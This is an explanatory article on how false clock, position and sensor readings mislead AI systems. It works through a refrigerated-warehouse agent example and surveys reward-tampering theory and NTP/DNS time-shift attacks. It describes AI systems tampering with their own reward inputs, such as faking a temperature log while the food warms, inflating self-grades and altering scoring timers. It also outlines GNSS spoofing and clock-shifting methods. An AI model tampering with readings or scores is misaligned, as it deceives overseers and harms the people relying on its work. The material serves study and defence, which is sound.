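# Tampering with the clocks, locations and sensor readings that AI objectives depend on

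## What is a reference signal, and how does an objective come to depend on one?

A reference signal is an externally measured quantity, such as time, position or temperature, used to judge whether an AI system has met its objective or what it may do. An objective is whatever people have trained or told the system to achieve, including the limits they have placed on it. The objectives "finish by midnight", "stay inside the yard" and "keep the food below 4 °C" each depend on a reference signal. The system has access only to a reading, which is the value that reaches it, and this can differ from the true time, position or temperature.

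Tampering means deliberately making a reading differ from the truth. It can make an AI system do the wrong thing even when nothing is wrong with the system's model, instructions or software. Security engineers know the problem from satellite navigation, computer clocks and industrial equipment. AI researchers came to it by asking what a learning system will do when it can influence the signal used to score it.

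### An agent that runs a cold store

Imagine an AI agent that runs a refrigerated food warehouse. It buys as much of its electricity as it can at the cheap night rate, cools the loading dock shortly before a lorry arrives, and keeps the food below 4 °C. So it needs a clock, the lorry's position and a thermometer.

The agent is imaginary but the job is real. Trellis' *Why this cold storage warehouse operator warmed up to artificial intelligence* describes how the company Lineage overcools its frozen-food buildings overnight, or whenever power is cheap, and then turns the freezers off until the temperature climbs to a preset level. Chen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Cold*, turned a similar task into a formal control problem. Every minute, a controller chooses how hard to run the compressors, using as little energy as possible while every room stays within its temperature limit.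 The stored cold, beyond what the rooms need to sit exactly at the limit, is a quantity $x$ that changes as

$$x_{k+1} = \rho x_k + q_k - q_{\mathrm{in},k}$$

where $q_k$ is the cooling that the compressors supply in minute $k$, $q_{\mathrm{in},k}$ is the arriving heat load and $\rho$ is the fraction of stored cold that survives a minute. The temperature rule becomes $x \geq 0$. In a working store a controller would have to infer $x$ from room temperatures. A thermometer that reads too low would then enter this sum as stored cold that does not exist, and the compressors would idle on the strength of it.

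Language models can already control equipment, at least in simulation. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) trained reasoning models to run the cooling storage of a simulated Tokyo office building hour by hour. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave current models control of cameras, laboratory instruments and household devices, some of them simulated. In each task, the model issues a command, receives an observation and uses it to choose the next step. In its best configuration, GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on the simulated household. Dai and colleagues warn that a model with access to a device will not necessarily check what its commands did.

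### From the quantity to the objective

Measurement specialists call the route from a quantity to a number a measuring chain. The official definition, JCGM's *measuring chain*, describes a single signal path from a sensor to an output element, and Electropedia's *measuring chain* (2001) gives a recording or storage device as one possible last link. When an AI system acts on the number, its objective becomes a further link in the chain.

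| Link | Night rate | Lorry | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantity | The hour | Where the lorry is | The temperature of the food |
| Sensor | An oscillator inside a computer | A satellite receiver in the cab | A probe in the room |
| Transmission | Time messages over a network | Mobile network and tracking service | Cable and gateway |
| Stored reading | The server's system time | The last position received | The newest line in the log |
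| Objective | Buy when the rate is low | Have the dock cold on arrival | Stay below 4 °C |

In the last column's example, somebody could change the air around the probe without changing the food, so that the sensor works perfectly but its reading misleads. They could also alter the probe or its calibration, replace the value on its way to the server, or overwrite it in the log. The agent would behave identically in all these cases because it sees only the log. The remedies have little in common, though. For example, protecting the message doesn't stop anyone from changing the air around the probe. Somebody could also leave every reading alone and raise the limit from 4 °C to 8 °C. That would be an attack on the objective itself, which falls outside the definition of tampering because every reading stays true.

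Dai and colleagues could grade their models because an independent evaluator had access to the true state of each task. A warehouse normally has no such evaluator, and its manager looks at the same log as the agent.

A computer's time of day depends on several layers, which Davis traces in *Time as an Attack Surface*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group. The lowest is an oscillator, whose ticks the computer counts and whose pace drifts with temperature, voltage and age. The operating system turns the ticks into a time of day, and network messages or satellite signals correct it. On a rented cloud machine, the time usually comes from the host computer, which belongs to somebody else. An error at any layer passes to the layers above it, often unnoticed.

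A language model sits one layer higher still. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models by default treat their context as if no time passed between messages. In its main tests, the host software gave models the time by inserting timestamps, and the researchers checked whether the models looked up old information again in the cases where people would. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The tests covered models from 2025, but they show that getting a correct reading to a model is a separate problem from getting the model to use it.

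The night rate also depends on a tariff, and the cheap period is not always at night. In a simulation in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a learning agent charged its cold-water tank mainly at midday, because rooftop solar power had made midday the cheap period. Its objective was cost, so the hour mattered only through a price table, which somebody could also get wrong or change.

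### Score, goal and permission

An objective can use a signal as a score, in training or in testing. For example, *AgentTime* (2026) describes a study called Timely Machine that rewards models for using all of a time budget measured on a real clock. If a faulty instrument distorts the score during training, the error shapes what the system learns, and repairing the instrument afterwards may not undo that.

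During operation, the signal serves as a goal. The agent compares the reading with a target and acts on the difference. A false reading affects the agent's decisions immediately, and that effect mostly ends when the reading is correct again, although damage such as spoiled food may already have occurred.

Permissions can also depend on a time or a location. A maintenance engineer's right to override the cooling may lapse at 18:00, or a robot forklift may be allowed to move only inside the yard. Davis gives many computing examples, including digital certificates with a first and last day of validity, login tokens that expire and administrator rights that last a fixed period. If a clock moves backwards, an expired credential can become valid again, and nothing looks broken because every cryptographic check succeeds. If it moves forwards, legitimate users can be locked out.

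In the same building, one clock may date the energy records used to score the agent, time the agent's purchases and determine when the engineer's override ends.

### Who tampers

Outsiders tamper because they profit from misdirecting the system. The lorry example closely resembles a real theft in November 2024. CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year* recounts how 24,000 bottles left Texas for a warehouse in Pennsylvania. Thieves posing as trucking companies had hired unsuspecting drivers and sent them to Los Angeles. The tracking data placed a truck within a couple of miles of the warehouse, and the logistics company asked the owner to confirm when it arrived. The article does not specify where in the chain the thieves faked the position, but the effect on the people waiting at the dock was the same. An outsider may also tamper because a payment depends on a single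 instrument, as in the case of a Paris weather station.

The system itself might also tamper with the reading when its own score depends on it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task people had in mind, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives. In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises its observed reward. Suppose the cold-store agent is scored on the temperature log and the electricity bill, and can write to the log. It would score best by recording 3 °C while leaving the compressors idle. AI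 systems under test have already altered the timers that scored them.

When an outsider falsifies the lorry's position, a more capable agent might help the owner by noticing that something is off, but an agent that does the tampering itself uses its skill against the owner. Training against one kind of tampering does not obviously protect against the other. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes an imaginary agent whose task is to put an apricot on a plate and whose reward comes from a button that a human observer presses. In a remark there, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that an agent trained merely to leave its own button alone might do poorly if somebody else began interfering with the button. He is more hopeful about an agent whose goal is about the apricot itself.

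### Broken sensors and bad measures

Many false readings involve no tampering. In Britain, a radio signal that shared the BBC's longwave infrastructure switched older electricity meters between peak and off-peak rates, as the UK government's *Government steps in to protect consumers with old energy meters* explains. The energy regulator, Ofgem, counted more than 600,000 such meters in January 2025 and fewer than 154,000 a year later, according to its *Radio Teleswitch (RTS) policy consultation decision and update on phase out* (2026). The signal reached the end of its life, and Changeworks' *RTS shutdown (Radio Teleswitch Service)* dates the final switch-off to 30 June 2026. A supplier's notice, OVO Energy's *Radio Teleswitching Service*, warns that a meter still in place may repeat its last schedule, out of step with the tariff, or stick at one price. The customer can then end up paying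 more.

Intent still matters because it changes which precautions work. Unlike a fault, a tamperer can choose when to act and keep each change small enough to pass for normal drift. Davis observes that industrial hazard analyses typically consider random clock failure but not deliberate manipulation, so a plant can be well prepared for clock failure and still be vulnerable to tampering.

A badly chosen measure is a different problem. The probe in the cold store measures air, but the owner cares about food. If the agent holds the air at 3.9 °C while warm pallets sit in the middle of the room, the food spoils even though every reading is true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls exploiting a misspecified reward "reward gaming", and reserves "reward tampering" for interference with the process that computes the reward. A better measure, such as a probe inside the pallets,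 can in principle prevent gaming but not tampering, because somebody can interfere with that probe too. The distinction is a little blurry, since Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with a reward's inputs as one variety of gaming. A workable test for tampering is whether anyone has changed the relation between the world and the reading, as an agent does when it chills only the air around the probe.

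### Jamming, spoofing, authentication and common-mode error

Much of the vocabulary comes from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, which supply position and time. Jamming drowns out a genuine signal so that no reading is available, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. *Foundational PNT Profile* (Brule, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides spoofing into two types. Measurement spoofing makes the receiver misjudge when a signal arrived or at what frequency, and data spoofing feeds it incorrect digital content. A system can detect the missing signal when it is jammed, and a clock that loses its reference can run for a while on its own oscillator, which engineers call holdover. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps reporting positions as if nothing were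 wrong.

Authentication proves cryptographically who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. It protects only the transmission link, so if the air around a temperature probe is colder than the food it monitors, the misleading reading will still pass authentication.

A common-mode error shifts several readings together, so that they still agree with one another. Ten thermometers behind one faulty gateway can all read two degrees low. Davis points to cloud computing, where a single fault in the provider's timekeeping can affect many otherwise separate systems at once. The tequila thieves produced much the same effect by faking tracking data, emails about a breakdown and a video of a stranded lorry, which all supported one another.

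### Why the dependence goes unnoticed

Programmers learn to distrust what a stranger types into a web form, but few are as suspicious of the system clock. Time, in Davis's words, is "treated as a given", so people see it as part of the infrastructure and rarely validate it as an input. Timekeeping also falls between infrastructure, platform, security and plant engineering teams, and often none of them owns it. When a clock goes wrong, the symptoms look like routine problems, such as failed logins or log entries in an odd order.

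*REALab* (2020) points out that standard formulations of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, assume that the reward the system observes always matches the true one. This assumption rules out tampering, so designers cannot represent it within the standard framework.

An objective can also depend on a reference signal indirectly. Brule and colleagues advise organisations to list the processes that use position and time data directly, and then the processes that rely on those. The cold store shows why the second list is needed. "Keep the food below 4 °C" doesn't mention a clock, but the agent must judge whether the newest temperature in the log is a minute old or six hours old. If the clock is wrong, the agent can mistake an accurate reading of 3 °C from last night for the current temperature.

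## What does theory predict when the reading and the truth come apart?

An agent that records 3 °C while its compressors stand idle ends up with a high score and warm food. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this gap a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. The agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Each state carries a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can. The corrupt-reward version has two rewards instead of one:

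$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

The true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ is the intended reward described earlier. The corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward $\hat{R}(s)$, the only number the agent gets. Where the instruments work, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. $C_s$ then turns every true reward into 1, so a robot that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower.

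The paper measures an agent's performance by its regret, or how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start how its world worked.

### A cold store with four settings

Suppose the cold-store agent can run the building in four ways. Its reward for a day is zero if the food goes above 4 °C. Otherwise, it is the share of the maximum electricity bill that the agent saves.

| What the agent does | Bill | Food | Log | True reward | Observed reward |
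|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the compressors on a fixed schedule | 50% | 3 °C | 3 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cools at night and coasts by day | 30% | 3 °C | 3 °C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cools only the air around the probe | 10% | 9 °C | 3 °C | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switches everything off | 0% | 12 °C | 12 °C | 0 | 0 |

When the agent cools only the air around the probe, the corruption function turns a daily true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 0.9. Over 30 days, an agent that maximises observed reward records 27 points but earns no true reward. An agent that knew about the probe would have earned 21 points of true reward from the night schedule.

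Practice doesn't help, because the probe's reading is wrong in the same way every day. Random noise would average out over time, and a learner can also overcome some deliberate falsification. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies an adversary who corrupts some of the rewards a learner receives. If there is no other noise, the learner can recover the true reward for each state and action by taking the median, once most of the samples for that pair are uncorrupted. The median can't correct the probe's error, because the cold air around it affects every reading.

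Everitt and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated grid. Its goal tiles were worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01.

### What an agent can learn from corrupt rewards

Without further assumptions, the answer is almost nothing. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem considers a set of possible worlds $\mathcal{M}$ that includes every true reward function and every corruption function. For any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

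$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, s_0, t)$$

where Reg is the regret in whichever possible world is worst for the policy. So the cleverest agent can do at most twice as well as the worst one.

The cold store example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the agent can choose only between the night schedule and the trick with the probe, whose true rewards are 0.7 and 0. If any corruption is possible, the same log would fit a mirror-image world in which the true rewards are 0.3 and 1. If the agent spends a share $p$ of its days on the trick, it loses an average of $0.7p$ a day in the real world and would lose $0.7(1-p)$ in the mirror world. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of those losses is 0.35 or more, half of the largest possible loss of 0.7.

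More thinking won't distinguish the two worlds either. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that when two worlds produce the same observations, single agents, teams and human organisations cannot tell them apart by further reasoning or discussion, but a new observation can.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also assume that there are some states designers know are not corrupt, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. All of the paper's examples violate what might seem a more natural assumption, that the observed reward is never off by more than some small amount, like the error limit on an instrument's data sheet. The cold store violates it too, with an error of 0.9.

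Limiting the number of corrupt states still doesn't guarantee low regret. The paper compares an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some worlds with limited corruption, both agents have an average regret of $1 - 1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, which is close to the maximum of 1. The Bayesian agent tries to maximise true reward and takes into account that some observed rewards are false, but it can't identify which ones.

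It helps the agent to learn about one state while in another, which the paper calls decoupled feedback. In state $s$, the agent sees a pair $\langle s', \hat{R}_s(s') \rangle$, which consists of a state $s'$ and the reward $s'$ appears to have when observed from $s$. For example, the cold-store agent might receive an inspector's report on last week's pallets this week, while it is running the night schedule. The cold air that distorted the probe's reading last week has no effect on that report.

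Under this arrangement, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero over time if it can observe every state either from a state that the designers vouch for or from more than $2q$ states. The proof relies on a majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, observing from three states is enough, and sometimes two are. Suppose there are only two states, and from both of them the agent sees that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be right, because any others would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary learner sees only the 0 while in the first state and only the 1 while in the second, which leaves three possible answers. The vote works only if at most $q$ states are corrupt, so it can fail if one fault affects every state the agent observes from.

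Careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the lab can meet the condition. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns goals by watching a person act, is a borderline case because the agent mostly learns about states close to its current one and may misperceive the person there.

When no such feedback is available, the agent can hold back from optimising too hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the agent can stay wherever it likes and good states are plentiful, its average regret is at most

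$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. In the grid, quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, though with a lot of variation between runs. The cold store is a bad place for this method. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would choose between one good setting and one corrupt one, and spoil the food half the time. If it had 99 good schedules to choose from, the risk would drop to 1%.

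### Two places to tamper

The corruption function doesn't specify where between the food and the score the number went wrong. In their 2019 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues split the route in two. In simplified form, the observed reward is

$$R\big(O(S; \Theta^O); \Theta^R\big)$$

where $S$ is the state of the world and $O$ is the observation it produces. The parameter $\Theta^O$ describes how the relevant facts turn into an observation, and $\Theta^R$ describes how the scoring program turns the observation into a reward.

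An agent that changes $\Theta^R$ tampers with the reward function. The cold-store agent would do this by editing the scoring program to accept 12 °C, which doesn't falsify the reading. An agent that pushes $\Theta^O$ outside its intended range tampers with the function's inputs, which does falsify the reading. The cold-store agent could do this by cooling the air around the probe. The intended range matters because some variation is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows.

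Designers can remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function by building the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would replace that function. An agent that considers changing the rule to accept 12 °C then evaluates the warm food by the current 4 °C rule and finds nothing to gain. This remedy doesn't carry over to tampering with inputs. The agent can consult the scoring program's code, but nobody has a formula for how an entire warehouse produces a thermometer reading.

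Everitt and colleagues analyse motives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Input tampering follows such a path, from the action to $\Theta^O$ to the observation to the reward, but the path shows only that a motive is possible. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement strictly beats doing the task, when actions can change the observation without changing the state behind it. It also found that language models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward.

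An agent has less reason to tamper with its inputs if it guides its actions with the same instrument that is used to score it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' toy worlds, an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. Doing so raises its score but also blinds it. If the scorer uses a separate camera, the agent can fool that one and keep its own view clear, so it has a stronger motive to tamper.

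### Scoring what the agent believes

In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy for input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues develop. He suggested computing the reward from the agent's belief state instead of from the raw observation. A belief state is an internal summary of what the agent has seen and done, which an agent that plans ahead needs in order to predict what will happen next.

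Suppose, for simplicity, that the food warms by 1 °C an hour without cooling. When the food is at 3 °C, the agent directs the cold air at the probe and switches off the rest of the cooling. Six hours later the log still shows 3 °C, but the agent remembers what it did and believes that the food is at 9 °C. The plan scores 0.9 if the score is based on the log, but 0 if it is based on the agent's belief. The agent could have worked out the second score before it started.

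Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent would not turn to tampering with its beliefs instead, because it chooses actions based on its present beliefs about the future. It expects that fooling its future self would leave the food warm, so it rates that plan poorly, even if its future self would be happy with the result.

But this remedy works only if the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, since otherwise nothing would make the belief state track it. The scoring program must also interpret the belief state correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9), so the same scoring program would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a motive to block changes to its own model. Everitt and colleagues avoid that motive by having the agent plan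 as if its current model will make all its future decisions.

Reading a system's beliefs is hard in practice because modern systems don't store them in a form that people can interpret. The alternative is to ask the system and train it to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answer that its evaluator would accept. Such an agent behaves identically to an honest one during training, but its answers differ later, when the evaluator makes a mistake.

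The result is worse if the evaluator already makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, because every fully capable agent then becomes a simulator of the evaluator. For example, if the people who grade the cold-store agent's reports rely on a log that is sometimes false in a predictable way, the best-scoring report is the one that matches what the log will lead them to believe. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, or the possibility that behavioural training produces an honest agent by luck.

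### Feedback as an object in the world

*REALab*, introduced earlier for its criticism of the standard framework, also offers a replacement. In its corrupt-feedback decision process, the agent sends a query $K$ at each step along with its action. The feedback provider answers with true feedback $D$, but the agent receives

$$\tilde{D} = c(S', K, D)$$

Here $S'$ is the state of the world after the action. The corruption function $c$ depends on that state, and therefore on what the agent has done. Feedback can be a reward, a demonstration or a piece of advice. The true reward is used only to evaluate the agent afterwards.

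The researchers built this into a 3D simulation in which feedback has to pass through physical objects. A pair of blocks stores a number as the distance between them along one axis, and an agent that bumps into a block changes the number. The next update repairs the damage if the agent moved one of the blocks, but if it moved the other, every later value is wrong too.

*REALab* describes three agents whose task was to collect apples in a room with such blocks. An ordinary reward-maximising agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third received advice on the value of each possible action and maximised that advice one step at a time. It mostly collected apples, but when an apple lay next to a block, it picked up the block.

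Theory fits the third agent's behaviour well. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that makes agents deliberately short-sighted. It uses the same causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a short-sighted agent has an incentive to control only the immediate ones. Short-sightedness therefore removes the motive for tampering that takes several steps to set up, but not for tampering that takes only one.

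These experiments don't establish intent. The simulation measures the difference between the value the provider wrote and the value the agent read. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks undisturbed.

### Goals that the agent cannot steer

Sometimes the agent has to learn what its objective is. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

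They call a process uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Formally,

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The left side is the probability that the learning process $\rho$ assigns to the reward function $R$ after a history $h_n$ of actions and observations. On the right, $\mu$ runs over the possible environments, $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about them, and $\eta$ is a fixed rule that gives the right goal for each environment. The agent's actions affect only what it learns about $\mu$. In the example, this holds if the child knows that the parents agree on a career but not which one. Asking either parent then reveals which environment the child is in.

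A weaker condition requires only that the agent cannot shift the goal on average, but this leaves a loophole. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and before the toss the program can flip a switch that rewards it when its opponent wins. A win for white and a win for black are still each rewarded half the time, so the average goal is unchanged. But the program will flip the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

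### Motive and exposure

All these designs try to shape the agent's motives. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant with exactly the same goal as its user can still have reasons to interfere with what the user sees, for example to pass on private information or to learn the user's preferences from how they react.

The bigger gap is that neither approach guards against tampering by outsiders. Suppose an intruder chills the air around the probe during the six hours without cooling. The log again reads 3 °C while the food is at 9 °C, but this time the agent has no memory of redirecting the air, so it may well believe the log and leave the compressors off. Belief-based scoring then rewards the agent for a sincere but false belief. An uninfluenceable learning process has the same weakness. The equation stops the child from steering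 the answer, but it doesn't restrict anyone else, so somebody could impersonate the parent.

An agent can thus have no motive to falsify a reading and still be easily fooled by a false one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, makes the related point that a false belief about the current state can lead to a harmful action, just as a changed objective can. Another line of theory starts with this vulnerability to false readings. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) leaves the robot's motives out of the problem and models how it heads for the wrong goal because an adversary has altered its sensors.

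An agent's vulnerability to false observations depends partly on its memory. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies an adversary who knows the true state and chooses what the agent observes, within a set distance of the truth. In much of the earlier work, the agent could react only to its latest observation. The paper argues that an agent can do better by using past observations, because it may detect a pattern in them.

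The cold store gives a rough idea of how much this can help. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% suspicion that the probe is misleading. After six hours without cooling, its model of the building puts the chance of a genuine 3 °C reading at 0.1%, while a misleading probe would show 3 °C for certain. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion rises to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91$$

The agent's suspicion comes from its knowledge of how buildings warm up. An agent that looked only at the latest line of the log would notice nothing odd. But by the time the suspicion is this strong, the food is already too warm.

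A toy experiment shows the value of a second source of feedback that does not depend on the sensor. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated tiny controllers that steer a body towards food and last longer when they stay near it. Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals of the food sensor. Controllers that could no longer adapt steered away from the food. A population that was still evolving learned the new mapping, because food still prolonged the controllers' lives whatever the sensor showed.

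Theory from 2026 has not yet connected the problem of AI systems tampering with their inputs to the problem of false inputs misleading them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which aims to make neural networks learn and preserve care for people, treats falsifying a report and hiding an observation as input tampering and removes the incentive for both during training. Its guarantee applies once the system has correctly recognised who needs help and what its actions would do, which a false reading can prevent.

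Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, come closest to addressing both. They propose a system that only makes predictions and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of those predictions. The aim is for it to have no preference between outcomes, and so no motive to tamper. The training data also distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x is true". In the cold store, the data would record that the gateway reported 3 °C and treat the temperature of the food as a hypothesis for the system to assess, which is how we would want an agent to treat a reading that somebody may have falsified.

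The proposal classes direct measurements as facts, so a thermometer reading could enter the data as true unless somebody decides to treat the thermometer as a source that might be wrong. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for sorting facts from claims that might be wrong, but no finished algorithm. They also assume that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent, and they leave hostile queries for later work. The safety argument is relative to what the data support, so even an honest prediction can be wrong if the data are misleading.

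If a true and a false reading look identical to the agent, being honest won help it tell them apart, but it may still have safe options. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that a checker which decides what a system may do cannot be both reliable and useful if its decision depends on telling apart two situations that produce the same observations. One solution is to allow only actions that are safe in both situations. The fixed compressor schedule is safe in both because it doesn't depend on the probe. It earns 0.5 a day whether or not the probe is accurate, which is 0.2 less than the night schedule earns with an accurate probe.

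## How are computer clocks shifted, and what protects them?

The fixed compressor schedule works without a thermometer but still depends on a clock. If the warehouse server's clock is six hours fast, the cooling planned for two in the morning starts at eight in the evening, when electricity is still expensive. The oscillator that drives the clock drifts, so the server, like most computers, regularly requests the time from other machines, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP).

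### How a computer gets the time

NTP servers form a hierarchy with atomic clocks and satellite receivers at the top. Stratum 1 servers read those devices directly, stratum 2 servers get the time from stratum 1, and so on. False time from satellites can therefore spread down the hierarchy. The computer that asks for the time is called the client.

A message that carries the time is slightly out of date when it arrives, and the client needs to know by how much. NTP works this out from four timestamps:

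- $T_1$ is the time on the client's clock when it sends the request.
- $T_2$ is the time on the server's clock when the request arrives.
- $T_3$ is the time on the server's clock when it sends the reply.
- $T_4$ is the time on the client's clock when the reply arrives.

The client then calculates

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}, \qquad \delta = (T_4 - T_1) - (T_3 - T_2)$$

The offset $\theta$ estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. The delay $\delta$ is the total time the two messages spent travelling.

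Suppose the warehouse clock is 100 milliseconds behind a server's correct clock, and the server takes 10 milliseconds to reply. The warehouse clock reads zero when the request leaves, and all numbers below are in milliseconds.

| | Equal delays | Slow reply |
|---|---|---|
| Request travels for | 20 | 20 |
| Reply travels for | 20 | 80 |
| $T_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $T_2$ | 120 | 120 |
| $T_3$ | 130 | 130 |
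| $T_4$ | 50 | 110 |
| Delay $\delta$ | 40 | 100 |
| Offset $\theta$ | 100 | 70 |

With equal delays, the client finds the correct offset. With the slow reply, it moves its clock forward by only 70 milliseconds and stays 30 behind. If the request takes $d_1$, the reply takes $d_2$ and the true offset is $\theta_0$, then substituting into the formulas gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}, \qquad \delta = d_1 + d_2$$

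The formula for $\theta$ is therefore exact only when both trips take equally long. Neither trip can take negative time, so the difference between them can't exceed their sum, and the error is at most $\delta/2$. The client in the second column can calculate that the true offset is between 20 and 120 milliseconds, but not that its estimate is off by 30.

That limit assumes the server's timestamps are correct. If somebody adds an hour to both $T_2$ and $T_3$, the offset grows by an hour, but the delay stays the same because it depends only on the difference between them. A false timestamp can therefore move a clock by years, while a late message can move it by at most half the time the client will wait.

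### What depends on the clock

How far an attacker must shift a clock to cause harm depends on the system that uses it. *A Devil of a Time* (Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira, 2021) reproduces a list of the shifts needed for various systems. A shift of minutes is enough to disrupt Kerberos, a common login system, and the time-limited credentials that programs use to prove their identity to each other. A shift of hours affects Bitcoin. A shift of days affects the stored addresses that computers use to find each other, a shift of months affects the signatures that protect those addresses, and a shift of years affects website certificates.

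A software licence with an end date keeps working if the user sets the clock back. A server with a wrong clock writes log entries that don't line up with those of other machines, so an investigator may put cause and effect in the wrong order. A wrong clock can also make deadlines arrive early or late. An agent that runs on a schedule is especially exposed because the clock determines whether it acts. If the cold-store agent's clock jumps forward to 22:00, it starts buying electricity in the afternoon as if the night rate applied. If the clock jumps back a day, it may place yesterday's orders again.

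Clocks can also be wrong without an attacker. int08h's *Scalable, Lie-Detecting Timeserving with Roughtime* reports that the engineers who created the time protocol Roughtime attributed 25% of certificate errors in the Chrome browser to wrong clocks on users' own computers. The US Naval Observatory's time servers once gave a time that was wrong by 12 years, and routers and company login servers in several places failed. *Are NTP clients always right* (Konjerla, Moura and colleagues, 2025) describes the incident and points out that it had the same effect as an attack.

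### Three ways to supply false time

Ordinary NTP messages carry no proof of who sent them. According to Konjerla and colleagues' summary, Malhotra and colleagues found in 2016 that an attacker could exploit this, using forged or fragmented packets to shift the clock of ntpd, the reference NTP program, or to deny it service. Clients were vulnerable at start-up because many accept a large correction then. They still do, although developers have since fixed many of the specific flaws.

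This kind of attack is weak against a client that queries several servers, because the client will usually ignore one false reply among several true ones. Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020), in *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time*, also cite an estimate that only 0.0008% of NTP servers were open to one version that relied on fragmented packets. They therefore looked at the step before a client requests the time, when it finds its servers through the domain name system (DNS). DNS turns names such as pool.ntp.org into network addresses.

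Jeitner and colleagues showed that an attacker who cannot see a client's traffic could still plant false addresses in the DNS records the client relies on. The client would then send all its requests to the attacker's servers, whose replies would agree with one another. They tested the method on real networks, but only with domains they had set up themselves.

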